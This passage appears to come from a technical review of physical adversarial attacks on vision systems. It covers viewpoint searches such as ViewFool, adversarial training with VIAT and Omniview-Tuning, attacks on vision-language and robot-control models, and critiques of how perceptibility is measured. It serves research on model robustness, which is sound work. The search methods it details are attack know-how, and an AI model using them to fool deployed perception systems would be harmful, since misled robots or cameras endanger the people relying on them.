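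With unlimited time, 12 people chose the correct label for 98.9 per cent of the rotated images, while the best of five vision networks scored 70.1 per cent. Selecting images that had fooled a network might bias the test against other networks, so Ollikka and colleagues also compared results on the images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. On those images, people still scored nearly 100 per cent and the best network scored 82 per cent.

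People can therefore recognise rotated objects that classifiers miss, at least when the object is large and there are only two labels to choose from. This doesn't show that people could name the tiny, distant objects in Alcorn and colleagues' sample.

When Ollikka and colleagues showed the images for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, people's accuracy fell towards that of the networks. They conclude that people need extra processing time for unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) also cites earlier experiments in which recognition time rose in proportion to an object's angle from upright. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, uses the same amount of computation for every image.

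Ollikka and colleagues report that, in earlier work, EfficientNet failed on 14.5 per cent of random rotations, well below the 97 per cent error rate. EfficientNet's rate is lower because the network is stronger and the test excluded extreme distances, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Among the vision-language models that Ollikka and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly for 97.7 per cent of the rotated images, almost as often as people. The GPT-4 and Claude models did much worse on rotated images than on upright ones. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and one already came close to human accuracy, so Inception-v3's failures are a poor guide to how the best models of 2026 perform.

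### Searching for a chosen label

An attacker may want to cause a particular wrong label. Alcorn and colleagues tested this with the 50 wrong labels that each object had received most often in random poses, so every target was known to be reachable. They made 50 attempts for each object and label. Each attempt started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps.

Random search reached the chosen label in a median of 78 per cent of attempts, and gradient descent with finite differences in a median of 92 per cent. The comparison may favour finite differences. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbours. This gave nine numbers to optimise, and each step of finite differences required 18 renderings. If random search tried one pose per step, as their description suggests, it used far fewer renderings.

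Attacks using gradients from a differentiable renderer produced the target label in only 32 per cent of attempts. Alcorn and colleagues warn that this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the two renderers produced slightly different images. The researchers had matched the lighting by eye and subdivided the meshes by hand. However, finite differences also worked better in preliminary tests that used only the differentiable renderer, so its gradients probably contributed to the low success rate.

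This was the Neural Mesh Renderer, which Xiao and colleagues used successfully to move vertices. It approximates derivatives at an object's outline, and this probably matters more for changing pose than for moving vertices, because turning an object moves its outline across many pixels.

### Transfer to other models

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 per cent confidence. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9 per cent of these images per object, and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4 per cent.

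These rates overstate how well the poses transfer to AlexNet, which also misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses in a separate test. Choosing poses that fooled Inception-v3 therefore made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate. The networks also tended to make different mistakes. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 for 10.1 per cent of the images, and ResNet-50 for 27.7 per cent.

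The result for the detector YOLOv3 is more informative because it has a better control. Alcorn and colleagues used 13 objects that YOLOv3 could recognise in ordinary views. It failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, but on only 19 per cent of those that Inception-v3 labelled correctly with high confidence. Poses that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, even though YOLOv3 was trained on different photographs and uses broader labels, such as "car" and "truck".

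Real photographs can cause the same failures. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and rendered their own 3D models in matching poses. The network misclassified 98.3 per cent of the renderings matched to photographs of unusual poses. It correctly labelled about 45 per cent of those matched to photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, so something other than pose had probably caused many of the errors on those photographs.

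### Finding a region of bad viewpoints

A real camera is hard to position exactly, so a viewpoint that fools a model only at one precise position is of little use to an attacker. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for a region of viewpoints that cause errors. They represented each object as a NeRF, which they could build from 100 photographs, so the attack also works on real objects that have no mesh.

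ViewFool describes the region with a probability distribution p(v) over the camera's six numbers v. It looks for the distribution that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

The first term is the average classification loss over viewpoints drawn from p, where R(v) is the rendered image and y is the correct label. H(p) is the entropy, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out:

H(p) = −E[log p(v)]

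Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single point, because the average loss over several viewpoints cannot exceed the highest loss among them. The weight λ sets how much loss the attacker will give up for a wider distribution. For a Gaussian, doubling the standard deviation of one viewpoint parameter raises the entropy by about 0.69. At ViewFool's usual setting of λ = 0.01, that adds only 0.007 to the objective, so the distribution widens only where the loss stays almost as high.

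ViewFool draws viewpoints from a six-dimensional Gaussian passed through a function that keeps them within fixed limits. At each of 100 steps, it draws and renders 50 viewpoints, then adjusts the Gaussian's centre and spread with an evolution strategy. Dong and colleagues chose an evolution strategy because backpropagating through the NeRF would have required more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400 by 400 image.

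They tested 100 synthetic objects. The camera started 4 units from the object and could shift by at most 1 unit along any axis, a much narrower range than Alcorn and colleagues used. These are the error rates:

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 19% | 21% |
| Random, within the limits | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the learned distribution | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF image | 98% | 92% |
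| Centre of the distribution, original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

Random viewpoints caused errors in about half of the images. The search raised the error rate by 35 percentage points over a whole region, and by more at its centre. The last two rows show that most of the errors don't depend on flaws in the NeRF.

Adding entropy widened the range of viewpoints, as intended. With ResNet-50 as the victim, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees. The error rate across the distribution fell only from 92 to 89 per cent, and the error rate at the centre, measured on the original 3D models, rose from 87 to 91 per cent. A wider search probably makes the attack less likely to settle on a viewpoint where the network errs only because of a defect in the NeRF. Raising λ to 1 increased the standard deviation only slightly more, to 23.9 degrees, but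 reduced the error rate across the distribution to 77 per cent.

Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects with a phone, computed a viewpoint meant to cause errors for each, and filmed the object from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81 to 100 per cent of the frames for each of seven objects, including a school bus and two model warplanes. It labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame. This agrees with the football result, because an orange also looks similar from all sides.

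### ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues turned the viewpoints computed against ResNet-50 into a benchmark called ImageNet-V, which has 100 images of each of the 100 synthetic objects on a white background. They tested 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70 to 80 per cent on natural views of the objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V, achieved by a large vision transformer, was 49.85 per cent.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type. Neither training against pixel attacks nor common forms of data augmentation, such as mixing distorted copies of an image, helped much. These methods change the image only in two dimensions, so they add no new views of an object, such as the underside of a chair.

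Later models have passed 50 per cent. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unmodified Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 77.3 per cent on ImageNet-V. The comparison with the 2022 classifiers is imperfect, because a CLIP model's score depends on which labels it may choose from. Still, the gap suggests that training on billions of varied images made models much less sensitive to these viewpoints. An attacker who computed new viewpoints against Meta-CLIP itself would probably find more errors.

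### Training on bad poses

Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding misclassified poses to AlexNet's training data. The error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. The rate fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent for seven other objects from the same classes, such as a different school bus.

The network had seen just one 3D model per class, so it could learn that model's colours and markings instead of what school buses have in common. The training setup also made the known objects easier to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues put the rendered images into 30 new classes alongside ImageNet's 1,000, and all the renderings had the same grey background. As they point out, the network could use that background to rule out the original 1,000 classes and then only had to tell 30 objects apart.

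VIAT, a method from Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used ten objects in each of 100 classes, nine for training and one for testing. It searches for new bad viewpoints as the network improves. With W for the network's weights and i for the object, the training problem is

min over W of Σ_i max over p_i of { E[L(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i)] + λ · H(p_i) }

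The inner maximisation is ViewFool's search, which finds the viewpoints where the current network does worst. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those viewpoints. The two steps alternate because the improved network fails at different viewpoints.

Running the full search for 900 objects after every weight update would be far too slow. VIAT runs it once for all objects, then updates only one randomly chosen object per class in each pass through the data. Objects of the same class have similar bad viewpoints, so VIAT also reuses distributions between them. It replaces ViewFool's single Gaussian with a mixture of 15 Gaussians, because an object can have several regions of bad viewpoints. For example, a sofa might be hard to recognise both from behind and from directly above, and a single Gaussian would tend to cover only one of these regions.

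These are the accuracies on adversarial viewpoints of the held-out objects:

| Training data | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs and common views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Photographs and random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| VIAT with ViewFool's single Gaussian | 58.8% | 82.0% |
| VIAT with the mixture | 59.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT clearly generalised to new objects of the same classes, unlike Alcorn and colleagues' training, probably in part because it used more objects per class. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Training on random views alone gave about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70 per cent for ViT-B/16. Searching for bad viewpoints added another 16 to 26 points. Using a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one added only about one point, which could be chance with 100 test objects.

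The improvement was much smaller on other image collections. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9 to 37.4 per cent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and from 64.7 to 66.0 per cent on the multi-view collection CO3D. This is partly because these collections don't concentrate on the worst viewpoints, but the small gains also mean that training on synthetic objects did little for ordinary recognition of real ones.

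Ruan and colleagues also report that ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT scored 75.49 per cent on ImageNet-V+, a larger benchmark with 1,000 synthetic objects, while no other model exceeded 30 per cent. ImageNet-V+ has the same number of objects and classes as the collection that supplied VIAT's training objects. If the two sets contain the same objects, the network had trained on 90 per cent of them, and the table above is a better measure of generalisation.

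An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), adds ViewRS, a method that certifies a radius around a viewpoint within which the network is robust. The certificate covers every viewpoint in that radius, including ones a search might miss.

### Adapting vision-language models

Training ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a graphics processor, according to the Omniview-Tuning paper. Omniview-Tuning adapts CLIP models with less computation by choosing the worst viewpoints from existing images instead of searching for new ones.

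CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Ideally, all views of a chair would have similar embeddings. Omniview-Tuning computes a weighted average embedding c_i for each object i and finds the five views whose embeddings z_ij are furthest from it. It then trains the model to minimise

L_text + λ · Σ_i Σ_(j in the worst five) max(d(z_ij, c_i) + m, 0)

L_text is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions, d is the distance between two embeddings, and m is a margin. The maximisation step chooses the five furthest views, and the minimisation step pulls them towards the average. Ruan and colleagues adjust only the worst views because forcing all the views together could damage what the model has already learned. For the same reason, they train only 6.6 million added parameters in a model of 151 million.

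They trained on 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects, both synthetic and real. These are the accuracies before and after, on ImageNet-V+ and two collections from other research groups:

| Model | ImageNet-V+ | OOD-CV, unusual poses | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.1% → 59.5% | 46.9% → 52.8% | 33.0% → 35.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.2% → 69.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 42.3% → 50.0% |
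| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.4% → 75.4% | 58.9% → 57.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |

The gains are by far the largest on ImageNet-V+. They may overstate how well the method works on new objects, because the training data include the collection that VIAT used, and ImageNet-V+ may contain the same objects. On the other two collections, the OpenCLIP models improved by 2 to 8 points, which is better evidence of generalisation. Meta-CLIP, the strongest of the three models before training, became slightly worse on both.

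The training also reduced accuracy on some tests by more than the averages show. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 lost 11 points on both CIFAR-100 (from 75.8 to 65.0 per cent) and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The larger ViT-L/14 lost 3 to 5 points on these tests.

Ruan and colleagues then replaced LLaVA's image encoder with one trained by Omniview-Tuning and checked whether LLaVA's image descriptions named the right object. Under the strictest criterion, the 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 21.2 to 26.4 per cent on ImageNet-V+ but barely changed on the real photographs of OOD-CV, going from 48.6 to 48.2 per cent.

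LLaVA performed worse on unusual viewpoints when it used either of two encoders trained to resist attacks that make small pixel changes. Its score on ImageNet-V+ fell from 21.2 per cent to 8.4 per cent with one encoder and 12.1 per cent with the other.

### Tests of recent vision-language and robot-control models

Omniview-Tuning's benchmarks use fixed images, most of them computed against older classifiers. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for 3D changes that mislead vision-language models, using only a single photograph of the object. Their method generates pictures of the object after a 3D transformation, much as ITA generates relit pictures. They report that people can recreate the resulting views with real objects and that the views still mislead the models when the background changes. The physical test matters because the generative model has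 to invent any part of the object that the photograph doesn't show, and mistakes in those parts, rather than the pose, could mislead the vision-language model.

Robots also encounter objects at different angles and under different lighting. *Eva-VLA* (2025) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It treats 3D transformations of objects, changes in lighting, and adversarial regions in the scene as optimisation problems, to find the worst cases of uncontrolled variation without collecting large amounts of data on a real robot.

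Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a robot receives a new image after each movement and may be able to correct an early mistake. Moving an object can also make the task harder, for example by turning a cup's handle away from the gripper. Attributing a failure to vision therefore requires checking that the robot could still complete the task if it knew the object's exact new pose.

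## Measuring how noticeable a change of shape or light is

Changes of shape, pose and light have no common physical unit, and the amount they change pixel values is a poor guide to how easily people notice them. Liu and colleagues show scenes in which new lighting or a new shape changed at least one pixel by about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. These images still look fairly natural, but a pixel attack of the same size produced an obviously unrealistic image.

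That comparison is biased against the pixel attack because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. A relit object reaches 0.82 if one spot on its side goes from bright to dark, while a pixel attack with the same limit can change every pixel by 0.82. Even so, a large pixel change can look natural.

People may notice a change because the altered scene differs from the original, or because the altered scene looks strange by itself. A dimmed lamp is easy to spot when the two scenes are compared, but looks quite ordinary by itself. Liu and colleagues want scenes that look natural. Xiao and colleagues want changes that people barely notice, and they criticise Liu and colleagues' lighting changes for being visible. Nearly all the measures attackers use compare the altered scene with the original, so they can't show whether the altered scene looks strange by itself.

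### Differences between two images

Zeng and colleagues measure perceptibility as the root-mean-square change in the picture:

p = √( (1/n) Σ ‖Δy‖² )

Here n is the number of pixels, and Δy is the change in a pixel's red, green and blue values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's lighting attacks on the classifier AlexNet had a p of about 0.026, which corresponds to a change of 4 levels out of 255 in every colour channel. For the attacks in Blender, the loss included the total squared pixel change, to keep that change small.

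This measure doesn't depend on where the changes are. Suppose a white object with brightness 0.8 fills half of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Dimming the light on it by 10 per cent gives a p of 0.10. Turning 50 of its pixels black to form a short scratch gives a p of only 0.04, although most people would see the scratch first.

A low p doesn't limit the physical change either. Zeng and colleagues argue that it does, because the rendered picture varies continuously with the scene. But continuity only guarantees that a small enough change to the scene makes a small change to the picture. A lamp that lights only the back of an object can become a hundred times brighter without altering the camera's view, though anyone standing behind the object would notice.

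LPIPS, which the relighting attack ITA uses as a penalty, compares features instead of pixels:

LPIPS = Σ_l ‖f_l(X) − f_l(X′)‖²

where f_l(X) stands for the features that a trained network extracts from the picture X at layer l. Liu, Ruan and colleagues chose it because it agrees with human judgement better than plain pixel differences do. Many of these features respond to edges and textures, so LPIPS should react more strongly to the scratch than to the dimmed light.

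LPIPS measures only how different two pictures are, not whether the lighting is physically possible. Relighting a room from noon to sunset changes most of the picture and can score high even if the result looks natural. A small shadow on the wrong side of a cup can score low because it affects few pixels. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find visible changes that barely affect the score.

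### Distances between two surfaces

The simplest measure of a change of shape is the largest displacement of any vertex, max ‖Δv_i‖, but it ignores how the displacement varies across the surface. On an object 2 units wide, a smooth bulge that rises by 0.02 over a distance of 0.5 tilts the surface by about 2 degrees. Spikes of 0.002 on triangles of height 0.02 tilt it by almost 6 degrees. The spikes therefore disturb the shading more, although their largest displacement is a tenth as big.

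Xiao and colleagues measure the size of their attacks with their smoothing term, the Laplacian loss on displacements. It averaged 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for DenseNet, on meshes scaled to fit between −1 and 1. If this is the plain sum in their formula, the same score on a car four metres long could come from a single vertex that sticks out by 8 millimetres, which someone might notice. On a mesh with 10,000 vertices, it could also come from differences of about a tenth of a millimetre between neighbouring vertices all over the car, which they might miss.

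Attacks on point clouds often use the Chamfer or the Hausdorff distance. For points p on the original surface P and points q on the altered surface Q, these are

Chamfer = (1/|P|) Σ_p min_q ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_q min_p ‖p − q‖²

Hausdorff = max( max_p min_q ‖p − q‖, max_q min_p ‖p − q‖ )

The Chamfer distance averages over all the points, which hides isolated defects. If 10 of 10,000 points stick out by 0.1, or 5 per cent of the object's width, they add about 0.00001 to the Chamfer distance. If the whole object instead grows by half a per cent, which nobody would see, the Chamfer distance is five times as large. The Hausdorff distance depends only on the worst point, so it ranks these two cases correctly, at 0.1 and 0.005, but it is the same for one spike as for a thousand spikes of the same height.

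### Curvature and distances along the surface

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, blame such straight-line distances for the spikes and distortions that earlier attacks on point clouds produced. They propose preserving distances measured along the surface instead. A deformation that preserves all of these distances is called an isometry. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an isometry, but crumpling a rubber sheet generally isn't, because parts of it stretch.

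Their attack, ε-ISO, aims for a near-isometry. If s(C) is the length of a short curve on the original surface and s(C′) its length after the deformation, the definition requires a constant n for which

(1 − nε) s(C) < s(C′) < (1 + nε) s(C)

An attacker can't easily optimise the lengths of all possible curves, so Miao and colleagues control the Gaussian curvature, which is the product of the strongest and weakest bending at a point. It is zero for a flat sheet or a cylinder, positive for a dome and negative for a saddle. At a mesh vertex v, they compute it as

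K(v) = (2π − Σ θ_i) / A

where the θ_i are the corner angles of the triangles that meet at v, and A is the area around v. On a flat surface the angles sum to 360 degrees, so K is zero. If six equilateral triangles with edges of 0.02 meet at a vertex and an attacker raises it by 0.002, the angles sum to only 358 degrees and K jumps to about 100. A sphere of radius 1 has a K of 1. The penalty is the average of (K(v′) − K(v))² over all vertices, so it is very sensitive to small spikes. Miao and colleagues add a Laplacian loss and an edge-length loss to prevent self-intersections.

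This penalty depends on the mesh as well as the shape. If the triangles' edges are half as long but the triangles tilt by the same angle, A falls to a quarter, K rises fourfold and the penalty rises sixteenfold, so scores from different meshes can't be compared.

Miao and colleagues support the method with a theorem, which states that two surfaces are ε-isometric if their curvatures differ by less than ε at every pair of matching points. The theorem guarantees less than it appears to, because the definition of ε-isometric allows any constant n, and a large enough n admits any smooth deformation with limited stretching. If n is fixed, the theorem fails for a flat panel stretched to twice its length, since the panel's curvature is zero before and after. The converse does hold, since Gauss proved that a deformation that preserves lengths also preserves Gaussian curvature.

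A perfect isometry can still be obvious to a viewer. If one side of a ball is pushed in so that the cap becomes its own mirror image, every triangle of the mesh keeps its shape and size, so lengths along the surface and the Gaussian curvature K stay the same. Both measures therefore score the dent as zero. A sharp fold along a line in a flat panel also scores zero, although it changes the shading abruptly.

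To make the altered shapes survive 3D printing, Miao and colleagues also changed how the attack allows for rotations and other transformations. Earlier attacks averaged the loss over random transformations. Their method, MaxOT, finds a varied set of transformations that weaken the attack most, then optimises the shape to work under those. They report that ε-ISO succeeded more often than three earlier attacks, including that of Zhang and colleagues, and produced more natural-looking shapes. They also report that the attack remained effective after they printed and rescanned the altered objects. The classifiers all worked from point clouds, so these results don't show how the shapes would look to a camera.

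In a later independent test, Tang and colleagues compared ε-ISO with their own cage attack. ε-ISO fooled PointNet 98.7 per cent of the time, but only 18.6 per cent after a filter had removed outlying points. The attack of Zhang and colleagues still succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time with the same filter. These results count against the argument that controlling curvature makes an attack harder to filter out.

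Participants' choices in the same study also did not match the surface measures. Tang and colleagues list ε-ISO among the three best attacks by their naturalness metrics, and its Laplacian score on PointNet was 0.93, compared with 3.48 for HiT-ADV (lower is better). But in their plausibility test, participants picked ε-ISO only 4.5 per cent of the time, far less often than HiT-ADV. They also picked Mani-ADV more often, at 9.3 per cent, although its curvature error was almost four times that of ε-ISO. The evidence is limited because there were few participants and they could name only the best result, so an attack that always came second would have scored zero.

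### Distances between two kinds of light

Liu and colleagues apply the same limit of 0.1 to every lighting coefficient, although a matte surface responds strongly to some and hardly at all to others. If a brightness of 1 appears as level 255, raising the constant coefficient by 0.1 brightens every face of a white object by about 23 levels, while raising a coefficient of order 6 by 0.1 changes a face by at most 1 level.

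The ℓ∞ norm also ignores colour. Adding 0.1 to the constant coefficient for red, green and blue makes the light a little brighter, while adding 0.1 for red and subtracting 0.1 for green tints the whole scene. Both changes have a norm of 0.1.

A better norm would weight each coefficient by its effect on a matte surface:

√( Σ A_l² (ΔU_lm)² )

Here A_l is the factor by which the surface weakens patterns of order l, so the harmless coefficients drop out. The result is proportional to the root-mean-square change in brightness over faces pointing in all directions, so it doesn't depend on the camera. It gives the same extra light equal weight on dark and bright faces, although people see it more easily on dark ones. It also doesn't measure how strange the light is, since a weak green glow from below changes the coefficients much less than moving the sun from left to right.

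### What Xiao and colleagues asked people

Xiao and colleagues ran the largest human study of these attacks, on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an altered object for 2 seconds, then had unlimited time to choose between two labels, the true class and the attacker's target class. The labels appeared in random order, and five people judged each picture. The 49 participants made 3,820 judgements, of which 99.29 per cent were correct.

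Xiao and colleagues report more judgements than their limit of 50 trials per participant allows, since 49 people could make at most 2,450. Perhaps some people took part in more than one session, or the limit applied separately to each network. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the score is close to 100 per cent.

A more important limitation is that the study asked people what the object was, not whether they noticed a change. A person who has to choose between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" will choose "aeroplane" even if the aeroplane is covered in dents. The study shows that the attack did not turn the object into something else, which matters because otherwise the classifier's answer might not be an error. It doesn't support the claim that people barely notice the change.

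### How to test whether people notice

Computer graphics already has a suitable procedure. In *Subjective and Objective Visual Quality Assessment of Textured 3D Meshes*, Guo, Vidal and colleagues (2016) showed more than 100 people two damaged versions of a 3D model side by side and asked which looked more like the original. They chose forced comparisons because these are more accurate than ratings.

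To measure how noticeable a change is, a researcher should show people an altered version and an exact copy of the original, and ask them to pick the copy. If people can't see the alteration, they will be right half the time. The researcher repeats the test with displacements of several sizes to find the size at which, say, 75 per cent of answers are correct, and that size can serve as the limit for an attack. If Xiao and colleagues had collected their 3,820 judgements on this question at a single size, they could have measured the share of correct answers to within about 2 percentage points.

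Passers-by usually have no original to compare with, so participants in a second test should see one object at a time and say whether anything about it looks wrong. Half of the objects should be unaltered, because even an unaltered object, such as a plain grey aeroplane, may look odd to many people. If participants call 60 per cent of the altered objects odd but also 55 per cent of the unaltered ones, the attack has done little to make the objects look odder.

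Lighting and viewpoint matter in both tests. Guo and colleagues placed their light above and slightly to the left of the viewer, because light from the front tends to hide defects. They also turned each object slowly in a 15-second video to show it from all sides. Xiao and colleagues showed still pictures and drew their light directions from within 60 degrees of the line of sight, which includes frontal light. Someone who walks around the printed object could easily see a dent that nobody notices in such a picture.

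### Scores from GPT-4o

Liu, Ruan and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o, instead of people, to rate their relit photographs. It used a 4-point scale and considered how natural the picture looked, whether it was physically consistent and how likely it was to be an attack. The original photographs scored 3.65. These are the scores for the altered ones, grouped by the CLIP model under attack:

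| Pictures | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA, random light | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| ITA, optimised light | 2.11 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Light spots | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| Shadows | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe their pictures as more natural than those from the two rival attacks, which use shadows and light spots. The scores support this only for the comparison with shadows. Averaged over the four models, their optimised light scored 2.15 and light spots scored 2.17. All the attacks scored between 1.3 and 1.9 points below the original photographs, which is far more than they differed from one another.

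The first row gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Random light doesn't depend on the model under attack, so its four scores should be about equal, but they range from 2.24 to 2.56. If the other rows are equally noisy, even some of the gaps between optimised light and shadows could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how the scores relate to human judgments, because Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no human ratings. GPT-4o is itself a vision-language model, the type of system the attack is designed to mislead, so unusual lighting might distort its ratings too. It may also react to traces of the image generator that people overlook, or miss a shadow that falls the wrong way.

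Researchers could settle much of this by having people answer the same questions about a random sample of a few hundred pictures, then checking how well their ratings agree with the judge's within each kind of attack. Agreement over the whole sample would not be enough, because a judge can achieve that just by separating the originals from the altered pictures. Until then, the scores are reasonable evidence that the attacks make photographs look less natural, but a poor guide to which attack looks best.

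### Measures from computer graphics

Researchers in computer graphics have studied a similar problem for decades, because compressing a 3D model also moves its vertices. *SJTU-TMQA* (2023), a collection of human ratings of distorted meshes, treats controlled tests with people as the most reliable method, and formulas as a cheaper substitute whose scores should correlate with human ratings. Few attackers have checked their measures against such ratings.

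Guo and colleagues review several formulas that have passed such checks. MSDM2 compares local curvature statistics, FMPD compares the overall roughness of two meshes, and DAME compares the angles between neighbouring faces. A 2013 survey found that all three are excellent predictors of human ratings. DAME looks particularly useful for attacks on images, since the angle between two faces largely determines the contrast in their shading. Unlike Gaussian curvature, it would register the rim of the dented ball and the fold in the panel.

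Some of these formulas also include visual masking, the tendency of one pattern to hide another. A small bump is harder to see on tree bark than on a car door, but the displacement norms that attackers use give it the same value on both. Guo and colleagues found large differences between objects when they adjusted the damage by eye so that each model covered the range from excellent to poor quality. The mildest simplification removed 80 per cent of the vertices from a scanned dwarf, but only 30 per cent from a model of the Hulk.

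Most of these formulas estimate how bad visible damage looks, not whether anyone can see it. Guo and colleagues point to a 2016 method by Nader and colleagues that predicts the threshold at which a change to a mesh becomes visible. The method assumes flat shading, with one brightness per face. Liu and colleagues' renderer also uses flat shading, so an attacker could use the predicted threshold as the limit for each vertex instead of a single limit such as 0.002.

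Comparing rendered pictures can also work. For meshes without texture, a 2016 study found that some image measures predict human ratings very well, especially a multi-scale version of SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. This may not extend to lighting, since Guo and colleagues cite evidence that popular image measures, including SSIM, fail to capture the errors renderers make when approximating indirect light.

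None of these formulas is guaranteed to stay accurate under attack. Researchers tested them on compression, smoothing and simplification, which damage a mesh without regard to the formula. An attack that minimises DAME would favour changes that DAME underrates, so its results would still need to be tested with people.

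## Success rates of physical-parameter and pixel attacks compared

Success rates are comparable only if the attacks have the same limit on the size of the change. Zeng and colleagues set this limit in the rendered image, so the same limit can apply to both a pixel attack and a change of lighting. Their experiments are the main evidence that physical parameters are harder to attack than pixels.

### Results with a differentiable renderer

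The experiments used rendered objects from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, and two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained to sort them into 55 categories. AlexNet labelled 73.59 per cent of the test images correctly and ResNet-34 79.35 per cent. For the attacks, up to five images were chosen from each category, those that ResNet-34 labelled correctly with the most confidence. Removing 22 that AlexNet had mislabelled left 233.

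Each attack could take up to 120 steps, and the program cut back any pixel change of more than 18 levels out of 255. A "combined" attack changed normals, light and material together. Zeng and colleagues also attacked a model that answers questions about simple rendered scenes, using 100 scenes for which it had answered every question correctly. The columns headed p give the root-mean-square change in the picture, in thousandths:

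| What the attack changed | AlexNet | p | ResNet-34 | p | Question answering | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 | 96.33% | 2.1 |
| Normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 | 83.67% | 6.8 |
| Light | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 | 48.67% | 9.5 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 | 8.33% | 12.3 |
| Normals, light and material | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 | 90.67% | 8.8 |

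On ResNet-34, a pixel attack changed each colour channel by about 0.75 levels, and a material attack by about 8. The p values seem to be averages over successful attacks. If so, the ResNet-34 material figure comes from only eight images, probably among the easiest to attack.

The gap between physical-parameter and pixel attacks varies by parameter. On ResNet-34, attacks on surface normals had a success rate 11 percentage points below that of pixel attacks, and attacks on material were 96 points below. Adding light and material to the normals attack raised success by only 5 to 7 points, so normals account for most of the combined attack's success. The combined rate therefore has the same weakness as the normals rate, because the altered normals need not fit any real surface.

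Choosing the images with the highest confidence probably widened the gap between pixel and physical-parameter attacks. Leaving out easier images hardly affects a pixel attack that succeeds almost every time, but it removes many of a weaker attack's successes. Zeng and colleagues used ResNet-34's confidence to choose the images, which may also be one reason why lighting and material attacks succeeded less often on ResNet-34 than on AlexNet.

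### Results with Blender

In Blender, the attacker could change 14 numbers: five for the light and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. Zeng and colleagues attacked 102 images, again choosing the ones with the highest confidence, and estimated the slopes by finite differences. These are the numbers of successes:

| Model | Steps allowed | Physical parameters | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
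| AlexNet | 500 | 14 of 102 | 99 of 102 |
| ResNet-34 | 200 | 6 of 102 | 102 of 102 |
| Question answering | 500 | 22 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

In the question-answering test, each object had its own parameters and the scene had three lamps, so the attacker controlled more than 14 numbers.

The number of steps strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. When the pixel attack on the question-answering model was allowed 1,200 steps instead of 500, its successes rose from 66 to 93. Zeng and colleagues don't report results for the physical attack at 1,200 steps. The attacks on ResNet-34 also had fewer steps than those on AlexNet, so having 6 successes against AlexNet's 14 doesn't show that ResNet-34 is more robust.

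The loss for these attacks included a penalty proportional to the squared change in the image, rather than a fixed cap on pixel changes. A change five times as large receives 25 times the penalty, which discourages the broad changes that lighting and rotation produce.

Using finite differences to estimate gradients may have added to the difficulty. For the classifiers, Zeng and colleagues varied each parameter by only 0.0001. If Blender's output was rounded to whole brightness levels, such a small change would have left most pixels unchanged, and the estimates would have been noisy. A pixel attack doesn't involve the renderer, so it can avoid this problem by using the network's exact gradient. It is unclear from the paper whether the pixel attacks did so.

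### Rebuilding a pixel attack from the scene

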